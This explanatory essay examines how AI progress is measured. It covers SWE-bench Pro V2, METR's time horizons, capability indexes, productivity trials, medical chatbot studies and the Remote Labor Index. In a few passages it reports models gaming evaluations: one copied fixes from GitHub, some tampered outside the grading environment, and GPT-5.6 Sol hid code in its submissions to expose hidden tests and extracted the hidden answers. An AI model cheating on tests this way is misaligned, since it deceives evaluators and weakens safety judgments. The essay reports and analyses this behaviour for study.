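Cheating could have a large effect on SWE-bench Pro scores too. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied the original repair from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The other 114 are almost 16% of the benchmark. But the model could solve about two-thirds of the 351 tasks without copying, so cheating on a task doesn't show that a model can't do it.

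### Whether benchmarks can be repaired

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that all these problems are fixable, and SWE-bench Pro V2 is good evidence of that. Dan and colleagues, some of them from Scale AI, fixed 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which took 23 engineers 404 hours. For each description they corrected, a second engineer who had never seen the original repair had to solve the task from the new text alone. The team also blocked internet access during the test and graded each repair in a fresh copy of the software, because some models had passed by tampering with things outside it.

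In a group of 27 tasks with corrected descriptions, 18 had not been solved by any set-up tried on the old version. All the leading models now solve 15 of those 18, so faulty descriptions caused most of the earlier failures. The best system, using Claude Opus 5, solved 99.4% of the whole benchmark.

That score also means the best models had already saturated the benchmark by the time it was fair. Dan and colleagues say that small differences between the top scores no longer reflect differences in capability. The benchmark remains useful for cheaper models, the weakest of which scored 87.2%. Dan and colleagues also acknowledge that blocking the internet does nothing about answers a model learned in training.

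Private tasks would help with leaks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), for example, has 100 new tasks written by experts and keeps 76 of them private. But new tasks can still have poor tests. DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch, partly to avoid weak tests, yet it lost more of its passes in Yao and colleagues' audit than either version of SWE-bench. Keeping tasks private also makes such mistakes harder to find, because outside researchers had to read SWE-bench's tasks to audit it.

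AI reviewers make frequent audits affordable. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an audit that covered 50 complicated biology tasks for less than $15, and its AI reviewers found faults that people had missed. But AI reviewers also make mistakes. When Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper version of their audit, the full version confirmed only about half of the cheaper version's decisions to reject a repair. Aggarwal and Hu used the same AI model to judge tests and to loosen them, so the model's loosening of a test was not fully independent evidence that it had been right to flag that test.

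Human reviewers also miss faults. Three developers approved each task in SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's later reviewers still found about 82 bad ones. Many of these faults became apparent only when AI models were good enough to write correct repairs that the tests rejected. Dan and colleagues therefore recommend using strong models to look for faults and publishing new versions of a benchmark as faults are found. Developers who want to compare the best models will still need harder tasks, which will also need auditing.

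## Turning many scores into one number and a trend

When a benchmark saturates, researchers move to a harder one whose scores are not directly comparable. A model can score 90% on the old test and 20% on the new one without having got worse. To tell whether AI is improving faster than it was a few years ago, people need a scale that spans many tests. METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, while a capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model.

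### Why one benchmark gives no long trend

MMLU is saturated and no longer measures progress among the leading models, which have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so models can hardly score higher without cheating.

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, could barely write a coherent paragraph, so a test hard enough for current models would show almost nothing about it. Putting the curves of several benchmarks side by side doesn't produce a trend either. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone looking at speech recognition scores in 2013, who might have forecast the scores for 2015 but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

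### How METR measures a time horizon

METR combined three collections of tasks to cover a wide range of difficulty. Since January 2026 it has used 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a software developer seconds, and 157 come from HCAST, a set of mostly longer software tasks. The other five come from RE-Bench, which gives experts eight hours to make progress on a problem in AI research.

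METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results:

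p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time the task takes people and p is the model's chance of success. METR fits h and β separately to each model's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The model's chance of success is then 80% on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is 30 minutes here. If β were 0.5, the 80% horizon would be only 7.5 minutes, although the 50% horizon would still be two hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's curve gives a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%. Someone who needs reliable results from the model would therefore have to give it tasks much shorter than 12 hours.

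A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI models usually finish them several times faster. A model with that horizon solves two-hour tasks about half the time overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project, so METR compares a model with a new hire or a freelancer rather than an experienced employee.

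METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. In its original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

### How much the result depends on the tasks

The trend changed when METR changed the tasks. METR enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and corrected some of the old ones (METR, 2026). The estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell by 35%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Among models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest.

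In a later check of its own statistics, METR (2026) found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. Oddly, when METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The real model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and fitting those failures makes the curve slope gently, so it reaches 50% only at longer task lengths. Removing the failures allows a steeper curve.

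A handful of tasks can matter just as much. Excluding the tasks that METR has published lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because that removes five RE-Bench tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

The estimated growth rate is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the times humans took on tasks as uncertain. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If METR had overestimated every task's length by half, every horizon would be too long by the same proportion but would still double at the same rate.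 An error that grew with task length would distort the growth rate more. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks. If it had, those tasks would look too short, and growth would look slower than it was.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks we can learn almost nothing from the method about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic. A computer can mark all of them, none involves working with or against anyone else, and few require careful use of a limited resource. METR itself lists these differences from real work.

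METR's latest results support what Witkin says about the tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), covers capabilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The fast growth so far has therefore been on tasks with checkable answers, and the same models can be much weaker where success depends on judgement.

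### GPT-5.6 Sol and three different answers

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

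| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

If a model cheats on an attempt, counting it as a failure assumes the model can't do the task honestly, which may be false, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that determine where the curve falls to 50%. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

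The longest tasks in the collection take people at most 30 hours. METR had warned in May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a figure of 270 hours comes almost entirely from extending the curve past the data. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest estimate would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest estimate would put it far ahead of both.

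METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models in software and research, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

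That was a reasonable inference, since a model with a horizon of nearly seven working weeks would probably have stood out on other tests too. But testers worry most about a model that suddenly departs from the trend, and the trend is a poor guide to such a model. METR also can't use GPT-5.6 Sol as evidence that the trend continued, because it assumed the trend had continued when it judged the model. Some of the other evidence came from OpenAI, whose legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

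### A capability index

METR has to pay people to find out how hard each task is. A capability index works this out from the AI models' own scores. Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Each AI model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

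Nobody knows these values at the start, so a computer searches for the set that best reproduces all the scores testers have reported.

The method can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, and a newer model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. This puts the newer model two units above the old one, and the hard benchmark two units above the newer model. If the latest model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, it is four units above the old model, even though the two have taken no test in common. This result depends on the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, the same scores would put the latest model only three units above the old one.

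The same gain in capability also raises a score by different amounts, depending on where the model starts. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two more units of capability bring it to 88%, and another two bring it to 98%. On the index, a rise of 38 percentage points and a later rise of 10 therefore count as equal progress. This corrects for the way scores flatten near the top, but only if the questions the model still gets wrong are sound.

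The scale's zero and unit are conventions. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places other models relative to these two. GPT-5's score is about 15% higher, but that doesn't mean it is 15% more capable, just as 30°C is not twice as hot as 15°C. The estimates for older models are rough. The original GPT-4 scores 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, while Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

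### What the units mean

Some critics argue that there is no good y-axis for AI capability in general. To say that progress has sped up, we need equal distances on the chart to stand for equal amounts of capability. Benchmark scores, time horizons and index values all rise as models improve, so we can usually use them to tell which of two models is better. But nobody knows how to convert any of them into amounts of capability, and the same gain in score might stand for a larger gain in capability on one part of the scale than on another.

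The same time-horizon data can show very different trends depending on the scale. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, Claude Opus 4.5's was about five hours, and Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours. The step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 added more hours than all the progress before it, but it was little more than one doubling, compared with about 13 doublings from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

The choice of tasks helps explain why the growth looks exponential. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the share of HCAST tasks a model solves is enough to predict the trend. Suppose the tasks range from one second to 30 hours, with equally many in each doubling of length. That range contains almost 17 doublings, so the horizon doubles with each additional six percentage points of tasks solved. If a developer's models gained six points every four months, their scores would rise linearly while their horizon grew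 exponentially.

The capability index has a similar weakness. Other S-shaped curves could fit the benchmark scores about as well as the logistic one but would space the models differently on the index. The models would stay in roughly the same order, but a claim that one release was twice as big an advance as another might no longer hold.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to test how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty rose nearly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the time by ten. These results support METR's use of the logarithm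 of human time as a rough guide to difficulty, but not the assumption that every doubling is the same amount of progress.

The critics are right about claims such as "AI became twice as capable this year", but their argument applies much less to claims that keep their original units. For example, an employer doesn't need a universal scale of capability to understand that a model has an even chance of completing software tasks that take a newcomer 12 hours, or to check whether this holds for the company's own work.

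### The dispute over emergent abilities

An earlier version of this argument began in 2022, when Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities seemed to emerge suddenly as language models grew. On arithmetic problems, for example, small models scored near zero, while larger ones did far better. If abilities appear this way, developers may get little warning of a dangerous one. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring rule.

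Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. If a tester gives credit only when the whole answer matches, the expected score is p¹⁰. With p at 0.5, the score is 0.1%, so the model looks completely unable to do the task. With p at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the score is 11%, 35% and 60%. As p increases, this score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, while a tester who gave credit for each correct token would see steady improvement.

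The jump still matters. A bank transfer needs every digit of the account number, so a model that gets nine out of ten digits right is no use to a customer. Exact matching can be the better measure of when a model becomes useful, while partial credit shows earlier that the model is getting close.

The scoring rule explains many of the sudden jumps in benchmark scores, but probably not all of them. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues combined scores from many benchmarks and showed that several supposedly sudden abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves, which they could predict from weaker models. That year, Du and colleagues found that some abilities appeared only after a model had become good enough at predicting text, even when they replaced exact matching with smoother measures.

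In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure based on the same skill of predicting text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise at each token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. OpenAI published its models' perplexities and suggested that developers use the measure in shared safety standards. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports the idea but warns that the result depends on how a developer splits text into tokens and which text it uses. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. So even when an overall measure changes smoothly, it may not show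 when a particular ability will appear.

### Whether one factor explains the scores

Epoch AI can summarise a model with one number because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Psychologists found the same pattern in people's test results and explained it with a general factor, an unobserved trait that influences all the scores. Researchers have since applied this approach, called latent factor modelling, to AI.

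A factor common to several test scores may not be an ability. If someone tested children aged 5 to 15 on reading, running and arithmetic, their scores would rise together, mostly because older children do better at everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that model size has a similar effect on language model scores. Larger models tend to score higher on nearly everything, so researchers who run a factor analysis without accounting for size may mistake size for capability.

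Kearns built a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence its benchmark scores, with some measurement error. When fitted to results from a public leaderboard, it described the scores better than an ordinary latent factor model, and the dominant factor that had tracked size disappeared. It also predicted scores on tests outside the original set more accurately than an approach that derived capabilities from scores without allowing for measurement error.

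Epoch AI's index supports this criticism only in part. Meta's Llama 2 scores 94.5 with 7 billion parameters and 113.6 with 70 billion, so size matters a great deal within one family. But Google's Gemma 3 scores 130.7 with 27 billion parameters, while Google's PaLM, from three years earlier, scores 114.6 with 540 billion. The newer model is a twentieth of the size, and the intervals around the two scores don't overlap. The index must therefore reflect better training as well as size. Kearns's result gives more reason to doubt that "general capability" is a single thing inside a model than to doubt that newer models have improved.

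### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI argues that AI progress accelerated in 2024. The best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over one two-year period as over the previous one, and the fitted trend steepened by 90% in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

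Individual models' scores fit this account. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored only 2.5 points higher on the index than the original GPT-4, released in March 2023. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in December 2024, scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o.

The two measures have a lot in common, so they are not fully independent evidence. If we call log h a model's capability and log t a task's difficulty, METR's formula has the same form as the index's, except that the index gives each benchmark its own slope and METR gives one to each model. More importantly, METR bases difficulty on how long people take to do a task, which AI benchmark scores can't influence, so its result has some independence from the index.

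The tasks overlap much more, since both measures draw heavily on coding and other technical problems with checkable answers, which suit reasoning models especially well. Benchmark makers also released many harder reasoning tests from 2024 onwards. These separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older benchmarks. If testers add more of the tasks that new models are best at, a combined score can give those strengths more weight and exaggerate the speed-up. Epoch AI looked for the acceleration elsewhere and found it in a group of mathematics benchmarks but not in WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems.

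Fithian's result suggests another explanation for part of the acceleration in METR's time horizons. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across most of that range, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so even steady improvement would have moved models through it quickly.

But growth stayed fast after the models had left that stretch. The horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling about every 100 days. Even with the lower estimate of 7 hours for Opus 4.6, it doubled about every 130 days, compared with every seven months in METR's original trend. Progress on checkable technical tasks has therefore probably accelerated, though by how much is uncertain. The agreement between the two measures provides little evidence about other kinds of work.

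Perplexity doesn't settle the question. The perplexity values in OpenAI's chart barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and improved greatly from then to GPT-6.2. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses the later training that produced reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the chart is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

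People have since used the index to argue that progress at Anthropic has sped up. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. A doubled rate on the index means capabilities advanced twice as fast only if a point represents the same amount of capability before and after October 2025. METR also had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't judge how well that evidence supports the estimate.

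## Benchmark scores compared with results in real use

Time horizons and capability indexes only summarise what AI models did on tests. An employer wants to know whether programmers finish sooner with an AI model, and a health service wants to know whether patients choose better care with one. Researchers can test this with randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets AI help or which tasks people may use it for. They can also have experts judge an AI model's output on the kind of work clients pay for, or ask the people running a project whether they would accept its work.

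Results in real use can differ from benchmark scores because the real tasks are unlike those in the test, because the people who receive the work judge it by another standard, or because users leave out information or ignore a good answer. A developer who wants to close the gap has to know its cause. For example, giving a model more medical knowledge may not help a patient who forgets to mention a symptom.

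### Experienced programmers with and without AI

In early 2025, the best AI models could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by themselves, so people expected them to save programmers time. Becker, Rush and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

Sixteen developers took part. They had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and they listed 246 real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs and adding features. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor called Cursor. The researchers measured the effect as:

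S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers forecast that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the study they believed it had shortened them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Economics experts had forecast a 39% reduction in time, and machine learning experts a 38% reduction.

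The developers were reasonably good at forecasting how long each task would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about how AI affected those times, even after hours of using it. Users' impressions are therefore weak evidence that an AI tool saves time, a lesson METR (2025) considered more robust than the slowdown.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their code very well and worked on large projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about each project. Someone new to a small project might well have saved time with the same models.

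METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't establish that AI saved time.

METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they wanted to use AI for them. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

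A study can miss much of AI's benefit if it leaves out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has nine ten-hour tasks that AI cuts to nine hours each, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI saves 27 of the 110 hours, or about 25%. If the developer keeps the 20-hour task out of the study, the measured saving is only 10%.

METR now believes that AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much. It bases this belief partly on conversations with participants, although its first trial showed that developers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers, but some of its assumptions were chosen to favour large effects.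 METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and ones in which it chooses the tasks, because developers are increasingly unwilling to work without AI.

### Software repairs judged by maintainers

SWE-bench tests a model working alone, whereas the trial measured people working with a model on different tasks, to the standards of their projects' reviewers. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) kept the benchmark's tasks and changed only how the solutions were judged. Four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written repairs from SWE-bench Verified, most of which had passed the automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI model had written each repair.

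To allow for inconsistent judgements, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR treated 68% as a full score. If they accepted 34% of a model's repairs, the model would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower than they did on the automated tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that pass those tests.

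Some of the rejected repairs didn't fix the reported fault or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainer review is a stricter standard than the tests, but it can also hide progress. Maintainers accepted barely more repairs from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's repairs passed the tests and fell short only on code quality.

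The true gap may be somewhat smaller. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every repair that failed the tests, but OpenAI's audit found that many of the tests reject correct repairs. METR's own check, however, found a wrongly rejected repair in only one of 27 tasks. The models also had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what models can do, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

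### Medical advice with and without a user

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much the performance of AI medical assistants depends on the user. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home, and four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each one. The researchers randomly divided 1,298 British adults into four groups. Three groups each used a different AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

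The models did very well when the researchers gave them the full scenarios, but much less well when people described the scenarios to them.

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant's final answer | Below 34.5% |

The first drop came partly from missing information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. The second drop occurred because participants often left the right condition out of their answers, partly because only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct. The models could also be inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words,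 but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Participants who used a model chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the group without one. The group without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which participants using them scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with AI models playing patients, the scores were higher than those of real people and only weakly related to them.

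All three models date from 2024. OpenAI told CNA Lifestyle (*Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*) that ChatGPT's newer models answer health questions much better. One of the trial's researchers replied in Business Standard (*AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*) that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain.

*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 versions of ChatGPT on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement with newer models. The best version was right 74% of the time. But the format of a test can make models look worse than they are. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, recommended the right level of care in 63.6%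 of cases under exam-style rules and 70.1% when they could reply freely to messages like a patient's. Neither study had members of the public use the models, so neither can show whether people now benefit more from them.

Doctors usually get missing details by asking patients for them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) objects that medical benchmarks skip this step by giving models ready-made cases. It cites an older study of 80 new patients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

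Google's chatbot AMIE asks patients about their symptoms and medical history, suggests possible diagnoses and writes a summary for the doctor. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a study of 98 real patients who used AMIE before urgent appointments in 2025. The doctors watching the conversations never had to stop one for safety reasons. They noted one made-up statement and clarified medical points in five cases.

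None of the 98 conversations had a safety stop, but the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as 3%. The study also had no comparison group, took place at one hospital and was funded by Google's parent company, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The results are encouraging for chatbots that work under a doctor's supervision, but people using a chatbot alone at home have nobody to correct it. Finding out whether they now make better decisions would take another randomized trial with current models.

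### Freelance work, from 2.5% to 41.3%

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly as paid freelance work. The projects include product animations, floor plans and data analysis. On average, they took people 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

The AI model receives the written brief and input files and must produce the finished work. Three evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. In October 2025, the best system, the agent Manus, passed on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Rejected work included files that wouldn't open and videos lasting eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

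The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they could tell which projects should pass, because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each approved 2.5% of projects at random would agree on about 95% of them. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes harder to judge.

Scores have since risen quickly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which has the latest results, from November 2026.

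| AI system | Projects passed |
|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Part of the rise comes from better testing. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first models tested had only an hour per project and little of the software they needed, so their scores probably understated what they could do. The Center for AI Safety later allowed up to 24 hours and supplied more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second AI agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would.

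The models themselves have clearly improved too. Claude Opus 4.5 still passed only about 4% of projects after the testers extended the time limit and added software. Under the later set-up, Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, although its budget was $150 per project instead of $50. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no confidence intervals, but with 240 projects the margin of error on a score of 41.3% is about 6 points, so the 23-point rise from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is far too large to be noise.

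In October 2025, people could reasonably cite the index as evidence that AI models with high exam scores could do very little freelance work. Thirteen months later, the best model still failed most of the projects, but it passed about 16 times as many as the best system had at the start.

### The index as a benchmark

The usual doubts about benchmarks also apply to the Remote Labor Index. Its makers keep 230 of the 240 projects private, which reduces the risk of leaked answers. But they left out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, and anything that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser. Brand and Burnham point out that this favours multimedia projects. Each brief also contains everything the model needs, whereas real clients often change their minds or explain what they want only after seeing a draft. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores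 to mean that people delegate more tasks to AI, not that AI replaces whole jobs.

Scores vary greatly with the choice of tasks. In February 2026, the best score on the index was 4%. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations, AI work matched or beat professionals' work 74% of the time. On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, the best score was 30%. All three are supposed to measure economically valuable work, so someone writing about AI and jobs could have cited any of these numbers.

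The evaluators could be too lenient about faults that appear only in use. They imagine being a client and took an average of 11 minutes per project in the first tests, while a real client has to use the result. However, the professional's version automatically counts as a success, and the index doesn't measure how often a second professional would match it. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs they saw. If freelancers also often failed to match one another's work, 41.3% would be closer to human performance than it looks.

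Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for older models matched that of the human evaluators, then tested it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them but not for estimating how much work they can do. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI models are still poor at operating 3D software.

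The Center for AI Safety also checked whether METR's time horizons would work for these projects, and found that they would not. Models were less likely to succeed on software tasks that took people longer, but this pattern did not hold for these projects. For example, a professional can quickly transcribe a piece of music that a current model cannot, while the model may take minutes to finish digital art that would take a person hours.

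## How benchmarks change the research they measure

Reactivity is the change in people's or models' behaviour that comes from being measured. Benchmarks can cause it because researchers read the scores and change their plans. Anthropic included the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on freelance projects, among the results it published for Claude Fable 5.2. A developer that publishes this score has a reason to raise it, either by making its model better at freelance work or by training the model specifically for the kind of project in the benchmark.

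### Reactivity, Goodhart's law and performativity

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied reactivity in American law schools, which changed how they chose students and spent money after a magazine began ranking them. Reactivity can be good or bad, since a school might try to climb the ranking by improving its teaching or by spending money on brochures.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a law school could raise its employment rate by hiring its own graduates for a few months, which would do little for their careers.

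Performativity means that a description helps make itself true. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found this in finance. When economists published a formula for the price of stock options in 1973, market prices often differed from it. Traders then used the formula to decide what to buy and sell, and prices moved closer to it. This is the opposite of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less accurate once people target it.

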